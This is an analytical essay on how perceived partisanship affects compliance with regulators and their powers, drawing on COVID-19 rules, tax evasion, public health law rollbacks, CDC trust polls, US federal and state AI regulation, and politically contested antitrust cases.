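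Republicans had also just lost the White House, and *The health costs of losing political representation* examines whether losing a presidential election affects mortality more generally. But a reaction to the loss alone explains the timing less well, because both parties' death rates rose by similar amounts in the winter after the election and diverged only in the summer.

The deaths therefore suggest that partisan differences in behaviour can persist even when people may die as a result. They are much weaker evidence that people refused the vaccine because they suspected the government's motives. A Republican who refused it may have thought that the Biden administration was using it to gain control over people. Another may have distrusted drug companies, felt safe after an earlier infection, or followed friends who weren't getting it. The vaccine also wasn't clearly tied to one party, since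 companies had developed it with the Trump administration's support and Trump recommended it. Both states had Republican governors, and the federal government recommended vaccination but did not require it for most adults.

### Certificates and mandates

In 2021, several governments inconvenienced people who refused vaccination by requiring a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter places such as restaurants, nightclubs and large events. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that introduced certificates between April and August. They compared each country with an average of 19 others, weighted to match its earlier vaccination trend, and treated any later difference as the effect of the certificate.

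The University of Oxford reported that vaccinations rose well above the expected level in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland. The increase began about 20 days before the rules took effect and lasted until about 40 days afterwards. France gave roughly 8.6 million extra doses, or 13 for every 100 people. The rules had no significant effect in Germany, where more people had already had the vaccine, or in Denmark, where supplies were limited. People under 30 responded most. When the rules covered only nightclubs and large events, the largest increases were among people under 20, who presumably cared most about attending.

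Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues reported similar effects in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. In Canadian provinces, announcing a certificate raised weekly first doses by more than 60%. They estimated that by the end of October 2021, certificates had increased the share of eligible people with at least one dose by up to 5 percentage points in Canadian provinces, about 5 points in Germany, 8 in France and 12 in Italy. Their result for Germany conflicts with Mills and Rüttenauer's, which shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without certificates. The Delta variant was spreading in the same months and could have persuaded some people to get vaccinated without any new rule.

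More than 200,000 people marched against French certificates on several Saturdays in the summer of 2021, but vaccinations still rose. The government had attached a penalty to refusing, and staff at the door could check certificates, though it had not convinced its critics that it was right or well-meaning. In terms of the compliance inequality, a higher expected penalty for refusing made up for a weaker sense of duty. However, none of these researchers compared the government's supporters with its opponents, so certificates may have worked mainly on people who had never got round to making an appointment. Oxford's summary describes the young as complacent about vaccination, which is different from distrusting the president.

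American evidence is less encouraging. In a 2024 paper in *PNAS*, Stephen Rains and Adam Richards found no significant change in COVID-19 vaccination in the weeks around the introduction of state mandates. States with mandates later had lower uptake of COVID-19 boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned vaccine restrictions. The gap was widest where people had already been less willing to get vaccinated. States did not adopt mandates at random, so the comparison can't prove that the mandates caused the later decline, but it is consistent with backlash. The flu results are the most worrying because a regulator could win compliance with one order and then find people less willing to follow its other advice. Some legislatures also reacted by limiting health officials' powers.

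### Forged vaccination cards

American vaccination cards were made of paper, and anyone with a printer could copy them. In August 2021, prosecutors in Manhattan charged a woman with selling about 250 forged cards through Instagram for $200 each. They alleged that, for another $250, an accomplice at a medical clinic would add the buyer's name to New York State's vaccination database. Some customers apparently expected employers or officials to check more than the card. Even a better check would probably not eliminate evasion, because people can bribe whoever keeps the records.

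A case in Utah shows how evasion can become less risky when the government changes. In January 2023, federal prosecutors charged a surgeon over a scheme that allegedly distributed more than 1,900 false vaccination cards and threw away the doses. Attorney General Pam Bondi, a Trump appointee, had the charges dropped mid-trial in July 2025 and praised the surgeon for giving patients a choice. People who break a rule from the other party may reasonably expect leniency if their own party wins the next election, which lowers the expected penalty even if the current government enforces the rule vigorously.

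Prosecutions can't show how common forgery was or why people bought the cards. Many must have wanted only to keep a job. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues surveyed 1,733 American adults in December 2021 and found that 42% had misled others about COVID-19 precautions or ignored the rules, for example by breaking quarantine. Wanting life to feel normal and wanting to exercise personal freedom were among the most common reasons. People who cited freedom may have been acting on political distrust, but they could equally have resented the same rule from their own party.

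### Taxes after a change of president

Cullen, Turner and Washington (2021), in *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion*, avoided several of these problems by studying income tax. They looked at strongly partisan counties when the presidency changed parties. A Republican county, for instance, was aligned with the president under George W. Bush and stopped being aligned when Obama took office, while a Democratic county became aligned on the same day.

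When a county came into alignment, its taxpayers reported more of the kinds of income that are easy to hide. Employers report wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), so leaving them off a tax return achieves little, but a plumber paid in cash may be the only person who reports that income. Suspicious claims for the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages, also fell, as did the number of returns that triggered an audit and the number of audits that found more tax owing. According to the American Economic Association's *The politics of tax evasion* (2021), hiding income is also a form of political protest for some Americans.

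As a made-up example of the comparison, suppose a Democrat replaces a Republican as president, and reported self-employment income then rises by 6% in Democratic counties and 4% in Republican ones. The economy may have caused much of the growth in both groups. If reported income would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both, the gap of two percentage points is the effect of the change in alignment. When a Republican later wins, the gap should reverse.

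This isolates the effect of alignment much better than the pandemic studies do. Each county is compared with itself before and after the election, so lasting differences between counties in wealth, occupations or honesty largely don't affect the result. Voters in a heavily partisan county rarely decide who becomes president, because swing states do. Taxpayers also gain nothing personally by paying, whereas someone who stayed home in April 2020 was less likely to fall ill. And the same agency collects the tax before and after the election, on similar forms.

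Changes in evasion may not explain all of these results. A new president may change tax policy in ways that help some counties more than others, or business owners in the winning party's counties may become more confident and actually earn more. Higher earnings alone would not explain why suspicious credit claims and unfavourable audits fell, so evasion probably fell too. It is harder to say why, because alignment changes two beliefs at once. Cullen and colleagues found that people view taxes and government spending more favourably when their party holds the presidency. A taxpayer who hides income under the other party may think that the president is corrupt, or may simply expect an honest president to spend the money badly.

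### Companies and friendly politicians

Companies are harder to study because most records of their violations come from inspections, and the party in power influences how many inspections take place. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 factories are breaking a safety rule. If inspectors visit half of all factories at random, they will catch about 50 of the violators. If a new administration reduces inspections to 30% of factories, they will catch about 30. Recorded violations fall by 40% although no factory has changed its behaviour, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that companies comply more under a friendlier government.

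Emissions data avoid part of this problem. *Smokestacks and the Swamp*, by Emilio Bisetti, Stefan Lewellen and colleagues, compared industrial plants in congressional districts that Republicans had narrowly won with plants in districts they had narrowly lost. Plants polluted more and spent less on reducing pollution after a Republican win. Firms with several plants also shifted emissions away from districts with Democratic representatives. As Becker's theory of crime would predict, these firms polluted more where they expected politicians to be lenient. The study did not compare companies by their managers' politics, and much of the pollution was legal, so the results do not show whether managers who dislike a president break more rules. They do suggest that a regulator should watch companies that expect favours at least as closely as those that expect persecution.

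### How large the effects were, and who resembles whom

| Study | Comparison | Difference | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Counties that voted 81% and 41% for Trump, April 2020 | 11.5% more visits in the more Republican county | Different beliefs about the risk |
| Grossman and colleagues | Slightly Democratic counties under Republican and Democratic governors | 15 more minutes a day at home under Republicans | Republican governors gave their advice later |
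| Wallace and colleagues | Republicans and Democrats in Florida and Ohio, April–December 2021 | 7.7 points more excess deaths among Republicans | Differences in health or insurance |
| Karaivanov and colleagues | Vaccination with certificates and estimated vaccination without them | 5 to 12 points more people vaccinated | Fear of the Delta variant |
| Cullen and colleagues | Counties aligned and not aligned with the president | More easily hidden income reported when aligned | Real changes in income |

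Deaths and minutes spent at home can't be compared directly, but effects on vaccination can be compared roughly. The certificates raised vaccination by about as much as the president's party had affected it under Bush and Obama, when the partisan gap was 4 to 10 points. Because the vaccines and countries were different, this is only weak evidence that a well-enforced rule can make up for the compliance lost to partisan distrust.

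AI users most resemble the people in the pandemic studies. If they reacted to a restriction as Americans did to stay-at-home advice, most would change their behaviour and the partisan gap would be modest. But giving up a dangerous model mainly protects strangers. In that respect users are more like taxpayers, and their compliance may depend more on what they think of the government. Cloud providers could check customers as restaurants checked Covid certificates, but nobody would be checking people who run open-weight models on home computers.

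An AI company's release of a model is as visible to regulators as a salary that an employer reports is to tax authorities. Internal test results and accidents that nobody outside noticed are more like cash earnings, which are easier to hide. If AI companies behave as taxpayers did, distrust will mainly affect what they disclose about those tests and accidents. Cullen and colleagues could detect small changes by averaging over many counties, but a regulator with half a dozen companies to watch would have to inspect each one.

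## What happened to regulators' powers after partisan fights

People who distrust a rule can also ask politicians to take away the power behind it. If they succeed, the next official has fewer powers in an emergency, even if nobody distrusts that official. Public health has the longest recent record of this. Since 2021, first mostly Republican legislators and then mostly Democratic ones have reduced the influence of health agencies they had stopped trusting.

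### Laws that limited health officials

The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) counted 1,531 state bills on emergency health powers between January 2021 and May 20, 2022, of which 191 passed. Sixty-five of these laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, while 17, in 12 states, strengthened it. Counts vary with the definition. In September 2021, Kaiser Health News found at least 26 states that had permanently weakened health powers of some kind, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021). The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) counted 21 states that had limited emergency orders by governors and other state executives.

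The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) describes powers that officials lost. Kentucky's governor can no longer close businesses, restrict gatherings or impose quarantine for more than 30 days without the legislature's agreement. Ohio's legislature can cancel the health department's orders with a resolution that the governor cannot veto. Local health boards in Ohio can quarantine only people with a diagnosis or direct contact with a case, so they cannot issue a general order early in an outbreak. In Indiana, an elected council must approve local emergency rules that are stricter than the governor's.

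The Network, which advocates for public health agencies, blames these laws on a coordinated campaign against the agencies. There is also a reasonable case for some of the laws, because governors had spent about a year using powers designed for short emergencies, and legislators wanted a say.

Hostility between the parties is only part of the explanation. In Kentucky, a Republican legislature took powers away from a Democratic governor, but in Ohio and Indiana, Republican legislatures overrode the vetoes of Republican governors. Many legislators and voters probably just disliked the restrictions.

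Kentucky's law was first tested within months, in August 2021, when the state's Supreme Court cleared the way for the limits to take effect as the Delta variant spread. Governor Andy Beshear had to call a special session of the legislature, which scrapped the statewide mask rule for schools. Most school districts then used their own authority to require masks, which the governor could no longer do on his own.

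State legislators were still removing health officials' powers in 2025. ASTHO's *Policy Trends Shaping Infectious Disease Prevention in 2026* reports that Kansas ended local health officers' authority to limit public gatherings, though the state health secretary can still order isolation and quarantine. Montana barred local health boards from requiring vaccines or medication as part of a quarantine. The pace has since slowed, and the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) lists seven vaccine-related bills mainly about public health authority, down from 31 in the association's 2025 report. Perhaps the anger has faded, or the states most willing to limit health officials had already done so.

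### What the Supreme Court took away

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule covering about 84 million workers at companies with at least 100 employees. The rule would have required these workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or to wear masks and take weekly tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had issued it under a law on workplace dangers. The justices held, six to three, that Congress had probably not authorised OSHA to regulate a disease that people could catch anywhere. OSHA withdrew the rule two weeks later.

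Suspicion of the government's motives played a part in the litigation. A lower court that had earlier suspended the rule noted that Biden's chief of staff had shared a tweet calling it a "work-around" for a federal vaccine mandate. But on the day of its OSHA decision, the Supreme Court let the same administration require vaccination for about 10 million workers at health facilities that take federal money, because Congress had given a different agency the power to protect those facilities' patients. Four justices would have blocked both rules, and distrust of the administration may have influenced some of them. John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, whose votes decided the outcome, distinguished the rules by what Congress had authorised.

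The decision constrains OSHA under every later president, even those whose motives aren't in dispute. A regulator that interprets an old statute broadly in one emergency may therefore prevent its successors from doing the same. This risk seems relevant to AI, which federal agencies have also mostly regulated under old statutes.

### Staff and money

Regulators also need people to exercise their powers. Julie Ward and colleagues surveyed local health departments about the period from March 2020 to January 2021, and 57% of those that responded reported harassment. The researchers also identified 222 departures of local health officials, 36% of them alongside reports of harassment. In Ohio, health director Amy Acton resigned in June 2020 after protesters, some armed, gathered outside her home. She later ran for governor as a Democrat, which probably confirmed some critics' suspicions.

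Employees also left for other reasons. Jonathon Leider and colleagues found that nearly half of state and local public health employees left their agencies between 2017 and 2021, and the wave of departures began before the pandemic. Many of these people would have left anyway because of low pay or retirement.

In August 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate had confirmed her. Monarez said she was dismissed after she refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. Several senior officials resigned in protest because they believed their superiors were putting politics before science, whereas the earlier officials had left under public pressure.

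Funding has been less predictable. Indiana limited local health officers' powers in 2021 but later gave local health departments $225 million over two years, on the advice of a commission that its governor had appointed. The increase shows that legislators can distrust health orders and still pay for health services. In 2025, legislators cut the funding to $40 million a year, but this is weak evidence of political punishment because the state faced a large revenue shortfall.

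### Childhood vaccines

Resistance to COVID-19 rules spread to older vaccine requirements. In 2019, 79% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. By 2023, 57% said so, while Democrats' views had barely changed.

Behaviour changed less. According to the CDC, the share of kindergarten children who had received the MMR vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, while exemptions rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. These changes are small, but measles spreads easily once coverage falls below about 95%. ASTHO, which represents state health officials, counted 1,798 confirmed measles cases in 2025 by late November, the most in more than 30 years. Politics can't explain all of these cases, since the largest outbreak began in a Texas community where vaccination had long been low.

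*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of Americans who considered childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 70% in 2022 to 57% in spring 2026, still slightly above the 54% recorded before the pandemic. In January 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that at least eight in ten people in each party were confident that the MMR and polio vaccines were safe for children. For COVID-19 vaccines, the figures were 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. People seem to have judged each vaccine separately, and the parties were most divided over the one that politicians had fought about most.

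School vaccine requirements have survived largely intact in state legislatures. In the year to July 2026, the Association of Immunization Managers counted 102 bills on vaccine requirements and exemptions, 84 of which would have loosened the rules. Only two became law, both in New Hampshire and both minor. One allows more kinds of health professionals to sign exemption forms. Public support may be one reason, since 77% of respondents in the Harvard poll, including majorities of both parties, still supported school requirements.

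### Trust in the CDC changes sides

In 2019, 64% of Americans told Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that the share among Republicans fell from 70% that year to 16% in 2021, and was still only 19% in 2024. After Donald Trump returned to office and appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary, Democrats' ratings fell from 65% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 20% in September 2026. Republicans' ratings recovered only to 32%, and the overall figure reached a record low of 26%.

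Several other polls measured trust instead of performance. *Americans' trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds* (Mogensen, 2026) gives the Harvard results by party, and CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports a poll that covered only advice on children.

| Question and dates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| CDC is doing an excellent or good job (Gallup, 2024 to September 2026) | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |
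| Trust the CDC's health recommendations (Harvard, spring 2025 to spring 2026) | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| Trust the CDC for reliable vaccine information (KFF, September 2023 to January 2026) | 88% to 55% | about 40% to 43% |
| Trust federal childhood vaccine recommendations (CIDRAP, June 2025 to March 2026) | 81% to 66% | 69% to 63% |

Democrats' trust in the CDC fell in all four polls, but only two now show them trusting it less than Republicans do. The wording of the questions probably matters, because a Democrat may think Kennedy runs the CDC badly and still believe most of what its scientists publish. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that when Pew asked for a general opinion in autumn 2026, 47% of Americans viewed the CDC favourably and 39% unfavourably.

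Some of this would happen after any change of president. Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) reported that Democrats' ratings of most agencies fell after Trump's return while Republicans' mostly rose, much as they had shifted when earlier presidents took office. But the CDC's earlier ratings suggest that this pattern explains only a small part of Democrats' collapse in trust. Trump was also president in 2019, when 70% of Republicans and 64% of all Americans approved of the agency's work, which implies that roughly 60% of non-Republicans did.

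Democrats' trust in federal health agencies may have fallen because they objected to specific decisions rather than to the party behind them. In 2025, Kennedy removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the government had cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Of the Democrats who had heard about the changes, 80% told KFF that they now trusted federal health agencies less. In the Harvard poll, 68% of the public thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health advice, so they doubted leaders' motives but did not necessarily see them as partisan.

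Republicans' slow recovery in trust is a more worrying sign for regulators, because it suggests that an agency that loses one party's trust may regain only some of it when that party takes power. In Gallup's figures, the CDC gained 13 points among Republicans between 2024 and 2026 but lost 45 among Democrats, leaving it with little trust from either party.

### States that replaced federal advice

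Democratic governors responded by setting up alternatives. California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025. The Washington Governor's Office's *Hawaii to join West Coast Health Alliance with Washington, California, and Oregon* lists Kennedy's removal of the advisers among the reasons. Later that month, ten northeastern states and New York City announced the Northeast Public Health Collaborative, which had already published its own advice on COVID-19 vaccines, according to AABB's *Northeast States Announce Public Health Collaborative* (2025). In October, 15 governors representing 129 million Americans launched a third group, the Governors Public Health Alliance.

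These groups give advice that openly conflicts with the federal government's. The American Public Health Association reported that the northeastern states told parents to vaccinate all newborns against hepatitis B after the new federal committee recommended otherwise. In January 2026 the West Coast alliance endorsed the vaccine schedule of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a doctors' organisation, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *West Coast Health Alliance*.

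The replacements can look partisan too. Members of the governors' alliance called it nonpartisan, but they were all Democrats, as Fierce Healthcare's *15 blue governors' new alliance is largest alternative public health coalition yet* pointed out. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that the organisation supporting the alliance had two Republican former governors on its advisory board. That helps a little, but it is unlikely to persuade many sceptics. The northeastern group seems to have taken more care to avoid looking partisan. Its announcement was less critical of federal leaders than that of the West Coast alliance, which condemned "blatant politicization", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Northeast states, New York City band together on public health*. It also included Vermont, whose governor is a Republican.

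By March 10, 2026, 29 states and the District of Columbia had rejected the federal childhood vaccine schedule, according to a KFF count reported by News From The States. They included all 24 states with Democratic governors, among them Virginia, which rejected the schedule soon after a Democrat replaced its Republican governor. About five states with Republican governors must therefore have rejected it too.

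Many states also changed their laws. State statutes had often used the federal committee's recommendations to determine which vaccines insurers must cover or pharmacists may give. In the year to July 2026, the Association of Immunization Managers counted 36 bills to loosen or remove these links, plus four related bills. Of these 40 bills, 14 became law. A year earlier, there were three bills in the same category. New Mexico, for example, now lets its health department write its own rules or follow doctors' organisations. The federal committee can still issue recommendations, but they carry less legal weight in states that loosened the links.

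Democrats therefore reduced a distrusted regulator's influence much as Republicans had in 2021, but their laws moved decisions to another body, so pharmacists and insurers still had official advice to follow. The Republican laws had often left nobody able to impose a restriction quickly. The Democrats' approach may have worked because people had other agencies to turn to. In the Harvard poll, 66% of Americans trusted their state health agency's recommendations and 70% their local agency's, compared with 50% for the CDC.

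### Biden's AI order and its return in another form

Federal AI policy has gone through a similar cycle more quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for mobilising industry. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule.

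Biden's AI order also covered civil rights, workers and immigration. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, in a document that revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. He might well have revoked this one even if nobody had called it left-wing. But the platform had singled it out, which suggests that the label at least made its repeal more certain.

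The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute to test models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". American partisanship doesn't fully explain the new name, since Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that year, under a Labour government that had kept most of its Conservative predecessor's safety policy. CSIS describes a wider international move away from the language of safety.

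The American institute lost its name and its first director but kept its main work. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models, and other leading developers joined them in May 2026. Shortly before Trump took office, Leicht argued that such institutes attract less opposition than binding rules do and can build credibility for later. The danger Leicht saw was that opposition to controversial rules would spread to the institutes. The American case partly supports this argument, because testing continued after the order ended. The institute was also small (Congress set aside up to $10 million for it for 2024) and could not compel anyone to act, so opponents had little to gain by closing it.

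The Trump administration came to want some of the discarded policy back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Within weeks, officials were considering a review of models before release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026), a critic of both presidents' approaches, compared this plan with the one Trump had revoked and called it "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive." The executive order issued in June made participation voluntary. A government that believes in a danger may rebuild a power it attacked as partisan, but here that took about 17 months from the revocation to the new order. The next president could revoke the new order just as quickly.

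### Why the state AI laws survived

State legislators had meanwhile passed their own rules. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. State attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Another attempt, as part of a defence bill, failed that autumn.

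Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. California's governor had signed S.B. 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act later in December. Congress has not overridden either law, although proposals to do so continue.

One reason is that the president cannot cancel state laws by decree. The laws are also much milder than the vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. The newer laws contain neither requirement, according to CSIS, and New York's legislators also dropped compulsory outside evaluation. Most large developers were already publishing safety plans of some kind, so the laws required little that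 was new, and companies have less reason to spend money fighting rules that cost them so little. The subject probably helped too, since catastrophic risk was a less familiar partisan target than discrimination, which Colorado's law covered.

### Who made AI safety partisan

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, blamed Anthropic for the wave of state laws. In October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In this account, safety advocates tied their cause to one company and one party, then complained when Republicans reacted to those ties. Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials, including the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported Kamala Harris for president. The company supported S.B. 53 and, according to CSIS, published a model framework intended to inform the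 debate over state laws.

These facts explain why a Republican might be suspicious, but they don't establish regulatory capture. A company that captures a regulator should normally get rules that burden its competitors more than itself. S.B. 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they fall on Anthropic and spare most start-ups, as Amodei said in reply to Sacks. A subtler version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Compliance was cheap for Anthropic because it already did most of what the law requires, and light rules could later become heavier ones that small companies can't afford.

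The opposing account is that critics called rules partisan to defeat them and would have opposed them anyway. The Republican platform described Biden's order by its most divisive parts and left out its testing requirements, which were less partisan. Republicans who proposed safety rules also met resistance. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed an AI transparency bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, in a legislature that Republicans control. This comes close to testing whether a critic would still object if the other party had written the rule, and it shows that the administration's hostility to state AI laws can't rest only on who supports them.

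Both accounts are partly right. Advocates gave their opponents real connections to point to, and the opponents exploited them. The charge probably persuaded more people because the federal institute, the Biden White House and Anthropic had drawn on the same small group of experts. In a field this new, a government that wants competent testers may find few people without such connections.

Political spending doesn't divide strictly by party either. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees opposed to strict state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The New York Times reported that Meta had committed $65 million to state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

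Leading the Future and Public First each support one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Some of its advertisements attacked Bores for his past work for Palantir, a contractor to the immigration authorities. That work was more likely than AI policy to anger Democratic voters. Public First's early advertisements supported Republicans, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ten-year ban on state AI rules. Donors on both sides apparently think they need allies in both parties.

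Their donations can still create suspicion. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump, so a Democrat might see federal leniency towards OpenAI as a reward. A Republican could just as easily see a safety bill as what Anthropic got for its $20 million. The amounts make both suspicions easy to believe, though neither donation proves that anyone bought a policy.

### Partisan distrust or a change of government

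New presidents normally reverse some of their predecessor's policies, and voters normally prefer agencies run by their own party. The effect of perceived partisanship is what remains after accounting for both tendencies, and it varies a good deal between cases.

| Change | Could an ordinary change of government explain it? |
|---|---|
| Ohio and Indiana limited health officials' powers | No, because Republicans controlled both states throughout |
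| OSHA lost its vaccine-or-test rule | No, because the Biden administration was still in office |
| Democrats stopped trusting the CDC | Only partly, because many had rated it well under Trump in 2019 |
| Trump revoked Biden's AI order | Largely, because he revoked dozens of others the same day |
| The AI Safety Institute lost its name | Partly, though Britain made a similar change |

Even where a change of government doesn't explain a change in a regulator's powers, perceived partisanship may not explain it either. Ohio's legislators may have acted because they resented lockdowns, and the Supreme Court applied its reading of a statute. The state vaccine laws of 2025 and 2026 are probably the best evidence that distrust itself has an effect. State legislators had relied on the federal vaccine committee for years under presidents of both parties, including Trump in his first term. A few states,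 including Colorado and Maryland, began loosening the links between their laws and the committee's recommendations in spring 2025, before Kennedy replaced its members. Most of the laws came afterwards, apparently because legislators no longer trusted the committee's advice.

Powers lasted longest when ending them required agreement from several people who didn't all distrust the regulator. A president could revoke Biden's order alone, but ending California's AI law from Washington would take a majority in Congress or a successful lawsuit. School vaccine requirements had defenders in both parties, including enough legislators and governors to stop nearly every bill against them. The AI testing centre had neither a strong law nor many voters behind it, but the companies it tested wanted to keep working with it. That protection is weaker because it lasts only as long as the companies find the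 arrangement useful.

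## Antitrust cases suspected of political motive

Taking powers away from a distrusted regulator usually requires a legislature or a court, and it takes time. A company under investigation has to react sooner, and antitrust cases show how companies do so. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce American antitrust law, which bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition and forbids competitors to collude. Companies planning a large merger must report it to both agencies. If officials are still worried after about 30 days, they can issue a Second Request, a demand for documents that the companies must satisfy before they complete the deal. To block the merger, officials have to convince a judge.

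### AT&T, Time Warner and CNN

In November 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, CNN's owner, for $85 billion. AT&T distributed television through DirecTV, and officials argued that it could make rival distributors pay more by threatening to withhold Time Warner's channels. The argument was plausible, but the lawsuit was unusual. According to Bracewell's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vertical Merger of AT&T and Time Warner*, the government had not gone to court since the 1970s against a purely vertical merger, one between companies at different stages of the same business. As a candidate, Donald Trump had promised to block the deal, and he disliked CNN's coverage.

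CNN's *Judge blocks AT&T's request to see White House communications about Time Warner* (2018) reported that AT&T planned to argue that the government was enforcing the law selectively. A Justice Department lawyer conceded that the president was "unhappy with CNN" but denied selective enforcement, according to StreamTV Insider's *Judge blocks AT&T's attempt to draw White House into Time Warner suit*. The department gave AT&T a list of written communications between the White House and the Antitrust Division, which apparently contained nothing improper. In February 2018, Judge Richard Leon refused AT&T's request for lists of conversations between the two and of messages sent through the attorney general's office, so AT&T would have had no record if the president had made his wishes known by telephone or through the attorney general.

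AT&T still won in June 2018, when Leon ruled that the government had not proved its economic case. Two days later he let the companies complete the merger, after they promised to keep certain arrangements unchanged during the appeal (Department of Justice, 2018). An appeals court upheld his decision in February 2019, agreeing that the government had failed to show that the merger would probably give Time Warner more bargaining power in negotiations over its channels (summarised in Justia's *United States v. AT&T, Inc*, 2019).

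The following month, *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Trump had told an adviser, Gary Cohn, to get the lawsuit filed, and that Cohn had refused to pass the message on. If the report is accurate, AT&T was right that Trump wanted the lawsuit, but the department may still have sued for other reasons.

### Why selective enforcement is hard to prove

Leon relied on *United States v. Armstrong*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision in a criminal case. Under *Armstrong*, a defendant must produce some evidence of selective enforcement before the government has to hand over its records on the subject. The evidence must show that officials spared others in a similar position and had an improper reason for the difference. Courts presume that officials act properly, partly because judges are poorly placed to decide which cases prosecutors should pursue.

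AT&T could name only one merger for comparison, Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal in 2011. But the government had sued over that merger too before settling, and the Federal Communications Commission had also been supervising it. Mergers involve different companies and markets, so officials can nearly always point to a legitimate difference between them. Evidence of an improper reason is hard to get because most of it is in the government's files, and a company needs some of it before a judge will let it look for more. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned in a brief that the ruling would make it "exceedingly challenging, if not impossible" for news organisations to get such evidence.

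The developer of a restricted AI model might find the test even harder to meet, because there are few comparable models and officials may keep their test results secret.

To prove retaliation for speech, a company has to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that officials did something that would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that they did it because of the speech. It does not need to find a rival that officials treated better. Anthropic, a frequent critic of the administration's AI policy, has also accused the government of retaliation.

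### The FTC and Media Matters

Media Matters is a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media. In 2023 it reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts, and several large advertisers left the site. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from the group, saying it was investigating whether advertisers had colluded in politically motivated boycotts. The D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that the demand covered the group's budgets, all its studies of social-media advertising, and its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

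ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and others had publicly described the agency's investigation of Media Matters as aimed at "progressives" and "leftists". Courts had already blocked investigations of the group by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri as probable retaliation. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reported that a Supreme Court decision has since left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

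Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand. She found that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", as quoted by Media Matters. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, noted that courts almost never stop such a demand before an agency has tried to enforce it. In October an appeals court voted two to one not to suspend Sooknanan's order. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", and the FTC warned that the order could undermine government investigations in general, according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

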